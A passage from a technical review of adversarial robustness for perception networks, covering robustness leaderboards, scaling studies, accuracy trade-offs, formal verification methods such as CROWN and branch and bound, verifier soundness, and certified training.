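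RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack and also lists lower accuracies found with other attacks. It excludes networks whose input gradients are generally zero, networks with random components, and networks that run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard test is reliable for them. Some of these exclusions seem justified in hindsight. In *AUTO-ART*, a review with a testing toolkit, Talluri (2026) describes defences that used an image generator to clean each picture before classification, and whose robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly. According to work that Talluri reviews, even TRADES masks gradients at some settings, so adversarially trained networks still need a strong test.

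### How robust the best networks are

In July 2026, Bunzel compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset and budget. The last column gives the average loss in clean accuracy across all the robust models in that group.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Best ordinary network, clean (%) | Average loss against similar design (points) |
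|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.50 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 | 8.52 |

On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary network makes about 5 errors per 1,000 unmodified images, and the most robust network makes 64. Those extra errors bring no benefit if nobody attacks the system. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.94% accuracy on unmodified images, which is 13 points below the best ordinary network but less than 5 points below the median ordinary network.

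The comparison between similar designs isolates the effect of adversarial training better, but it may understate the loss of accuracy. For standard ImageNet designs, Bunzel used the accuracy of ordinary networks trained with the original recipe, although better recipes exist. About half of the 184 matches, all on the CIFAR datasets, use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

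All four records in the table come from one technique. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) inserted a step before each activation function in networks that others had trained adversarially. The step replaces internal values close to their average over the training set with that average, which blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, and clean accuracy hardly changed. But the gradient through the step is zero near the average, so some of the gain could be gradient masking. Amini and colleagues ran an adaptive test on a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than the record-holding networks. If the whole gain were masking, the CIFAR-10 record would be roughly 73.7%, which would not change the overall conclusions much.

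The newest model on RobustBench in July 2026 dated from 2024, so the table may understate what current methods could reach. Recent papers often compare methods on small networks instead of trying to beat the highest reported accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, tests its method against eleven others on a small network, where a strong competing method reaches 81% clean and 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) judges that adversarial training is still effective against attacks but scales poorly with model size.

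Adversarial training can also make confidence scores less reliable. Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations are underconfident. The average difference between confidence and accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. A perception system that discards detections below a fixed confidence could therefore lose correct ones if its developers switched to a robust network without changing the threshold. Rescaling the scores removes most of the difference. Robust accuracy also varies a lot between classes, and is especially low for deer on CIFAR-10, so an average can hide a weak class, which in a car might be cyclists.

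### Scaling and the predicted plateau

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more data could raise CIFAR-10 robustness. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and varied the quality of the image generator. For perfect synthetic images, their main formula for the training objective's value on attacked test images is

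$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the constants come from fitting the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E remains however large they become.

According to the fit, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million parameters then beat it by about one point with the same training computation. A larger run on 500 million samples reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, and the MeanSparse record built on that result.

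In the long-run forecast, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The exact figure is not very reliable, because it is hundreds of millions of times the computation in any run in the study, and a better training method could change it. It seems much safer to conclude that scaling up this training method alone is impractical.

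Part of the plateau may come from the test itself. Under AutoAttack, the 73.71% network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the perturbed versions of these images. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid because the original label no longer fitted the picture. Some had become ambiguous, and in 39% of the invalid cases most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. If people classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

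The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive but weaker than it looks. The first figure is a long extrapolation, and the second depends on three colleagues looking at perturbations computed against one network. Nobody optimised those perturbations to fool people, so the second figure doesn't measure human robust accuracy. The study does show that the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can change the content of some pictures, although it is assumed to be too small to do so.

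Invalid images explain only part of the remaining errors. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and altered it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the region of images that a network assigns to a class fills nearly the whole space of images, every picture is close to it, which would explain why a small perturbation can reach it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust assigned a far wider range of images to a class than people would. The correlation doesn't prove that shrinking these regions would make a network robust. *Adversarial robustness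 does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which studied adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, also warns against equating a high robustness score with human-like perception.

Adding ordinary training data does not replace adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Attack success rates were about 3.2 points lower with ten times as much data and about 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so these figures don't separate the two effects. The attacks, which included geometric overlays and image corruptions, were made without access to the networks' gradients and without a limit on perturbation size. The results are therefore weak evidence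 about white-box attacks with small perturbations, which can reduce even a very accurate ordinarily trained network to zero accuracy.

### Whether the accuracy cost is inherent

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known argument that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their model, each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each random noise with a slight tilt towards the label. If there are 2,500 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a tilt of 0.06, their average has a standard deviation of 0.02, and a classifier that uses the sign of that average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.12 can reverse all the tilts, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that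 uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under this attack, where p is the probability that the strong feature matches the label. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data can't help, because the bound holds even for a classifier designed with exact knowledge of the distribution.

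The proof assumes that no feature is both perfectly reliable and hard to alter. The toy example behind TRADES similarly assumes that inputs with different labels lie within the attacker's reach of each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real image datasets fit these assumptions. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of images from different classes differs by about 0.21, or 54 levels, in at least one value. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 levels can make two images identical only if they start within 16 levels of each other. There is therefore a classifier that is both accurate and robust on all these images, and Yang and colleagues blamed the training methods for not finding it.

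A classifier can exist without being learnable from a limited number of examples. Choosing the class of the nearest training image would be robust on the training set, but it classifies new photographs poorly. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found are another difficulty. A perturbed horse can look like a deer, even though every real horse photograph is far from every real deer photograph. Such images limit robust accuracy more than they explain the errors on unmodified images.

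Leaderboard results offer some evidence that more training data improves both clean and robust accuracy. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 entry trained with extra images had 92.23% clean and 66.58% robust accuracy, while the best without them had 88.50% and 64.64%, although the networks also differed in size. On ImageNet the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. When the network and data are fixed, however, changing the method often raises one kind of accuracy and lowers the other. One of the rival methods in *Robust Alignment* has 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, and another has 81.90% and 49.40%. Their averages across clean and robust accuracy differ by only 0.05 points.

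Too little data and weaker methods probably explain a good part of the accuracy on clean images that adversarial training has sacrificed in the past. It is still unknown whether this loss can be eliminated. Among the CIFAR-10 models trained for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the smallest loss relative to the best ordinary network is 4.27 percentage points, for a system that blends a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Under the weaker ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the smallest loss is 3.76 points. Two robust models are about 0.4 points more accurate than an ordinary network of similar design, but differences in training recipe or design could easily account for that.

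### Detectors, segmentation networks and depth networks

Vehicles depend mostly on networks that locate objects, label every pixel or estimate distance, and there is much less evidence on adversarial training for these. All four groups of robust models in Bunzel's comparison are image classifiers, and no leaderboard of similar standing covers the other tasks. Published scores for those tasks are hard to compare because papers use different attacks and measures. For example, if a perturbation hides one of ten pedestrians in a frame, the whole frame is a failure under a strict measure, but a score averaged over objects drops by only a tenth, even if the hidden pedestrian is the one in the car's path.

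A detector's training loss has one part for the object's class and another for the position of its bounding box. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) computed a perturbation against each part and trained on whichever raised the total loss more. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) found that earlier robust detectors were less robust than they had seemed. It also found that detectors were much more robust when the backbone, which extracts image features, had already been adversarially trained as a classifier.

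Segmentation has a similar history. Its loss adds up errors over hundreds of thousands of pixels, so an attack can raise the loss on pixels that are already wrong without causing new errors. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, designed attacks that avoid this and found that earlier adversarially trained networks were weak or not robust at all. Starting from a robust ImageNet backbone gave much better results and cut training time by up to a factor of six. Training time matters because a 1,024 × 512 colour frame has 512 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and every attack step has to process them all.

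Many depth-estimation networks learn from video without measured distances, so adversarial training has no correct depths to compare their estimates with. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, instead used the network's depth estimate to reconstruct one camera view from another and trained on perturbations that made the reconstruction worse. They reported better robustness with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy on two networks. Their training perturbations changed a limited number of pixels by any amount, as a printed patch might, so the result does not show that networks can learn to resist small changes spread over the whole image with equally little loss of accuracy.

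## Proving robustness by bounding a network's outputs

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a network's answer. It calculates bounds on the network's scores that hold for every image in the perturbation set, rather than testing perturbations one at a time. The proof succeeds if these bounds guarantee that the correct class always scores highest.

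### The verification problem

The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the score of another class c. A network is robust on an image x within an ℓ∞ budget ε if, for every c other than y,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\delta)_y-f(x+\delta)_c\big]>0 .$$

A ten-class network has nine such margins per image, and all nine must stay positive. Verifiers rarely compute a margin's exact minimum and instead compute a lower bound, a number that the margin provably never falls below. If the bound for class c is 0.3, no allowed perturbation can make class c outscore the correct class. If the bound is −0.2, the true minimum could be −0.1, in which case an adversarial example exists, or it could be 0.4, in which case no perturbation makes class c win and the bound is too loose to prove it.

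A sound verifier never certifies an unsafe image as safe. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) distinguish complete verifiers, which settle every case given enough computation, from incomplete ones, which may fail to certify a robust image. Incomplete verifiers are much faster, and most complete verifiers run one repeatedly.

The difficulty comes from the activation functions. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every ReLU's input had a known sign, the margin would be a linear function of the pixels and easy to minimise. But 20 ReLUs with inputs of unknown sign allow up to 1,048,576 combinations of signs, and each additional ReLU doubles that maximum.

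No known method avoids this growth in every case, because verification contains a famously hard problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that turns such formulas into ReLU networks. A construction of this kind works as follows:

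1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.
2. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). With inputs of 0 or 1, it equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
3. One output is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
4. A second output adds up a − ReLU(2a − 1) over the variables. This is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

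The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Exact verification is NP-hard in this sense, but that describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Four tools in the 2026 competition settled all of the benchmark's 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables each.

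### Interval bound propagation

The simplest incomplete method, interval bound propagation (IBP), carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes z = Σ wᵢhᵢ + b from the outputs h of the layer before. Its lower limit combines the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights:

$$\underline{z}=\sum_{w_i>0}w_i\,\underline{h}_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_i\,\overline{h}_i+b .$$

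The upper limit on a neuron's weighted sum uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights, and the lower limit does the reverse. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input rises, so applying the ReLU to both limits gives valid limits on its output. The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

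An example network has two inputs, both 0.5, and each can change by up to 0.1. The network adds them to get s = x₁ + x₂, and its margin is ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 0.5) − 0.3. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so s lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The first ReLU therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.3 = −0.2. Because this bound is negative, IBP can't prove that the network is robust for this input.

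Since s is always above 0.5, both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, and the true margin is s − (s − 0.5) − 0.3 = 0.2 for every permitted input. The interval calculation reached −0.2 by setting s to 0.8 in one term and to 1.2 in the other. Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, gives the simplest example of this dependency problem, where x lies between 0 and 1 and interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1.

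The error compounds with depth. Durand illustrates this with a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, a rotation that a linear layer with two inputs can perform. Interval arithmetic must enclose each tilted square in an upright box, whose sides are 1.41 times as long, and then turn the box. After eight steps, the real square is back where it started, but the box's sides are 16 times as long as the square's. In ordinarily trained networks, IBP bounds are usually too wide to be useful after a few layers, although developers can train a network specifically to keep them narrow.

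### Linear bounds

CROWN, a widely used linear method, expresses each bound as a linear function of earlier values instead of a single number. In the example above, it writes the margin as s − (s − 0.5) − 0.3. The two s terms cancel, leaving a bound of exactly 0.2, which proves the image safe with no extra search.

The cancellation was exact because both ReLUs had inputs of known sign. A ReLU whose input z can be anywhere from a negative limit l to a positive limit u is called unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

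$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph. The calculation then runs backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with its lower line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. The new expression is never larger than the true margin.
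3. Substitute the formula for the layer before, and repeat until only pixel values remain.

The result is a linear function a·x + k that lies below the margin everywhere in the perturbation set. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball is a·x + k − ε Σ|aᵢ|, where ε Σ|aᵢ| is the same worst-case shift as for the linear pedestrian detector described earlier. For an ℓ2 ball, this shift is ε times the Euclidean length of a.

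The backward calculation can't start until every unstable ReLU has limits l and u. Treating each hidden neuron as an output and running the same calculation for it gives the tightest limits, but this takes most of the running time in a large network.

The choice of slope can decide whether the proof succeeds. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1 and the margin is ReLU(z) − 0.5z + 0.1. With slope 0, the lower bound is −0.5z + 0.1, which falls to −0.4 at z = 1. With slope 1, it is 0.5z + 0.1, which falls to −0.4 at z = −1. With slope 0.5, the z terms cancel and the bound is 0.1 everywhere, which is also the margin's true minimum.

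CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule, whereas its successor α-CROWN optimizes them by gradient ascent on the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can't overstate robustness the way a weak attack can. The program can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

Even the best slopes leave an error, because the method encloses each ReLU separately and ignores how the neurons vary together. Semidefinite programming captures products of pairs of neurons and usually gives tighter bounds, but it is far slower. Maleki and colleagues propose an intermediate method that tracks only selected pairs. They also save time by applying the slower method only to the rival classes that a faster one could not rule out. On a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, this cascade certified as many images as semidefinite programming and cut the average time by up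 to 86%.

### Branch and bound

A complete verifier removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. In the last example, it can consider z ≥ 0, where the margin is 0.5z + 0.1, separately from z ≤ 0, where the margin is −0.5z + 0.1. The minimum is 0.1 in both cases, which proves that the margin is always positive. The bounds with slopes 0 and 1 could not prove this.

Branch and bound repeats this step. The program picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem on the sign of its input, and computes a lower bound for each half. It discards any half whose bound is positive and splits the others again. If every branch ends in a positive bound, the image is safe. The process must finish for a ReLU network because each split settles one neuron, but the number of branches may double with each unstable neuron. Good bounds matter because they let the program discard a branch early and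 skip all the splits below it.

The program also has to use the condition that defines each branch. On the branch with z ≥ 0, the set of input images still includes some with negative z, and over the full range from −1 to 1 the expression 0.5z + 0.1 falls to −0.4. β-CROWN solves this by subtracting βz from the margin, with β ≥ 0. Where z ≥ 0, this can only lower the margin, so any lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 0.5, the expression becomes 0.1 for every z, so the bound rises from −0.4 to 0.1. The program tunes the β values together with the slopes, and it can process thousands of branches in parallel on a graphics processor.

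A verifier can also split the input range instead of the neurons. In a toy network that Durand analyses, splitting one input narrows the computed output range from [0, 22] to [2, 20]. Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs. It is infeasible for images, since halving the range of each value in a CIFAR-10 image would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

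Verifiers usually start by running an attack such as PGD. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the robustness claim is false and there is no need to search for a proof.

### What the best verifiers can prove

Research groups compare their verification tools every year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gets none if it reaches no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools competed in 2025. Thirteen competed in 2026. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with branch and bound, came first in both years.

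In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. We can learn little about perception from these totals, because almost a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN's results on the main-track image benchmarks most relevant to perception are more informative.

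| Benchmark | Networks | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifiers trained for certification | Six convolutional networks | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
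| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters, mostly one-bit | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| YOLO object detector | Much reduced YOLOv2, 52 × 52 pixel images | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

None of these shares is a certified accuracy, because the benchmarks use selected instances. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks leave out images on which plain CROWN can prove robustness, and the transformer benchmark also leaves out images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. The 60 instances on networks trained for certification include 18 that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to settle within 1,000 seconds each.

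A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple gives some idea of what branch and bound adds. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without branching. On CIFAR-100, it and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples, but SuperSimple proved nothing while α,β-CROWN completed 127 proofs. The comparison is a little unfair, because the benchmark excludes the images that suit SuperSimple, which also ran without a graphics processor. It still suggests that finding counterexamples is easier than proving robustness, and that hard proofs need splitting.

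The detector result is less impressive than it looks next to the others, because the proven property only requires that at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. The proof does not rule out extra false boxes, so the detector could still report a car that isn't there and make the planner brake.

### What limits scale

The VGG16 row shows that a network's parameter count poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties within the limit of about 20 minutes each. Some of those properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves most neurons with a known sign.

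The number of unstable neurons matters more. The Relusplitter benchmark shows this by rewriting a network to compute exactly the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes it harder to verify. The number grows with the budget, because wider input ranges give wider ranges inside the network, and it tends to grow with depth as errors accumulate. In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) occasionally ran out of memory on a network with 17 million parameters because it had so many unstable neurons. Their remedy is to replace the ReLUs that contribute most to the error with linear functions, which need no enclosing lines, and then fine-tune the network with ordinary adversarial training.

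Time already limits the verification of small classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks trained for certification, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, using about 35 days of computing time without reaching an answer.

Those timeouts can distort comparisons between networks. At a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% of images unresolved, and a wider version had 60.28% with 14.33% unresolved. If every unresolved image were safe, their certified accuracies would be 72.62% and 74.61%. The wider network could therefore be more robust, and the measured gap of almost six points may be due to the verifier's timeouts.

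The competition's time limit for CIFAR-100 was 100 seconds per instance. A camera running at 30 frames a second captures 3,000 frames in that time, each far larger than a CIFAR-100 image. This kind of verification is therefore a laboratory test on selected images and cannot check frames as a vehicle drives.

### Vision transformers

Transformers, which many recent perception systems use, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention layers multiply varying quantities together and apply the softmax function, which involves exponentials and a division. Linear bounds on a product of two varying numbers always introduce some error. For example, if p and q both lie between 0 and 1, the standard linear lower bounds on pq are 0 and p + q − 1. At p = q = 0.5, both bounds equal 0, while the true product is 0.25. Splitting the range of p narrows this gap but does not close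 it, whereas splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the function exactly linear on each side.

The competition's transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and less than a thousandth of ViT-B's parameters. They use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation and reach only about 60% clean accuracy. The perturbation budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. In this setting, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

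A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, which would be a large advance, but there are reasons to doubt the result. ACT produced only 35 proofs on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. A false proof would also be hard to detect on the transformer benchmark, because its designers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples. Until somebody checks ACT's proofs independently, 123 is the safer figure.

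### How a proof can be false

A verification method's soundness proof applies to a vehicle only if the program implements the method correctly and the vehicle runs the same network that was verified, but either condition can fail.

Rounding is the subtlest problem. The mathematics assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A lower bound of 0.000001 computed through millions of such operations may therefore prove nothing. The strict remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this sense on ordinary processors, but they do not say so for graphics processors, which the largest problems require.

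The network's own calculations are also rounded, and its output depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. An image very close to the decision boundary can be classified correctly on one machine and misclassified on another. In 2026 the competition's organisers therefore tested every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the implementation. It is safer to accept a certificate only if its lower bound exceeds zero by more than the possible rounding error.

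Ordinary bugs are probably the larger risk. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of these are false proofs. Most of Agate's 955 came from a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck had none, although its developers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months.

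False proofs are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer for most difficult instances. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to address this. Its networks are trained to have hidden adversarial examples that PGD is unlikely to find, so any claimed proof of robustness on those instances is known to be false. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect answer in 2026 came on this benchmark, as did eight of NeuralSAT's. Another check is to run sample inputs through the network and see whether any hidden value leaves its computed range. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

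Some tools also report a property as "verified" without proving that it holds for every input. SobolBox samples inputs and reports that a property holds if the sampled outputs look safe, an approach its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

A correct proof may not apply to the network that is deployed. Developers often quantise a network before installing it in a vehicle, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest 0.001. Each weight changes by at most 0.0005, but together the changes can move the neuron's value by up to 0.5. A certified margin of 0.1 at that neuron would not cover that shift. The same problem arises if engineers simplify a network so that a verifier can handle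 it, as the designers of the transformer and YOLO benchmarks did, and then deploy the original.

One solution is to treat the rounding as a perturbation of the weights and bound its effect, and NNV now supports perturbed weights. The other is to verify the quantised network directly. The traffic-sign benchmark is an extreme test of that approach, because nearly all the parameters in its networks are single-bit. No tool proved any of its 45 properties. α,β-CROWN disproved 36 by finding counterexamples, and the other nine remain open.

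## Training networks so that they can be proved robust

How a network is trained strongly affects how much a verifier can prove about it. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at a perturbation budget of 2/255. The adversarially trained network withstood AutoAttack on 73% of test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image proved only 1.2% of the first 500 images safe. The other network, trained to be provable, withstood the attack on 71%, and the verifier proved 64% safe.

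### Why adversarially trained networks resist proof

PGD training doesn't directly penalise large weights that cancel each other out. It also doesn't directly penalise unstable ReLUs, which loosen the computed bounds because they are active for some inputs in the perturbation set and inactive for others.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, estimated how many neurons switch by running 50 noisy copies of each handwritten digit through a network. Networks trained adversarially had far fewer switching neurons than networks trained in the ordinary way. Networks trained on interval bounds had about a third as many as those trained with an advanced form of adversarial training.

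A network's size also affects whether its robustness can be proved. Wong and colleagues could prove robustness for nearly all of a small PGD-trained digit classifier's answers at a perturbation budget of 0.1. At the same budget, the verifier proved robustness for none of the first ten digits on the larger seven-layer network in CTBench, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

### Training on interval bounds

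Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, where adversarial training lowers the loss at an attack's best guess. The simplest version takes the limits that interval bound propagation (IBP) gives for the class scores and assumes the worst combination, with the correct class y at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. The cross-entropy of those scores is

$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{\,\overline{z}_i-\underline{z}_y}\Big).$$

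Suppose a network gives an image of a car the scores car 3, truck 1 and pedestrian 0, for an ordinary loss of 0.17. If the intervals extend 0.5 either side of each score, the worst combination is car 2.5, truck 1.5 and pedestrian 0.5, and the loss is 0.41. If they extend 2 either side, the worst combination is car 1, truck 3 and pedestrian 2, and the loss is 2.41. A worst-case loss below ln 2, about 0.69, proves that the network classifies the image as a car for all scores within the intervals, because the lowest score for car must then be higher than the highest score for any other class.

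The interval calculation is differentiable, so training can lower this loss either by widening the gap between the scores or by narrowing the intervals. Narrower intervals require smaller weights or ReLUs that stay off, and both restrict what the network can compute.

At the start of training, the intervals in a deep network are too wide for the loss to guide training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the usual schedule, which begins with a short warm-up on the ordinary loss. The budget then rises from zero to its final value over many epochs, exponentially for the first quarter of this phase and linearly after that. The original method also shifted weight gradually from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss. Later methods shortened the schedule by initializing the network with smaller weights and adding a penalty that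 stops the intervals from growing too wide.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

IBP training produces networks that can be proved robust but have poor clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 2/255, IBP reached 67.5% clean accuracy in CTBench, compared with 91.3% for ordinary training of the same network. Newer methods lose less accuracy by combining an attack, which underestimates the worst case, with interval bounds, which overestimate it.

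SABR runs PGD to find a harmful perturbation and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. In De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10, the box's radius was 1% of the full radius at a budget of 2/255 and 70% at 8/255. TAPS instead propagates intervals through the network's early layers and runs PGD on the later ones, searching among the hidden values that the intervals allow. STAPS does the same starting from SABR's small box.

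MTL-IBP is the simplest to write down:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

If PGD finds a loss of 0.30 for the car image and the IBP loss is 2.41, the mixed loss is 1.35 at α = 0.5 and 0.31 at α = 0.004. De Palma used these values of α for budgets of 8/255 and 2/255 respectively. Even a tiny weight on the IBP term can be enough to keep a network's robustness provable at the smaller budget.

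None of these mixed losses is a guaranteed upper bound, so a low value does not prove that a network is robust. A sound verifier must prove robustness after training, and this is harder than it would be after pure IBP training. For one MTL-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues cite, CROWN alone certified 51.35% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

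Training on linear bounds has mostly produced worse networks than training on intervals, even though linear bounds are usually much tighter on a given network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) summarises two explanations from earlier work.

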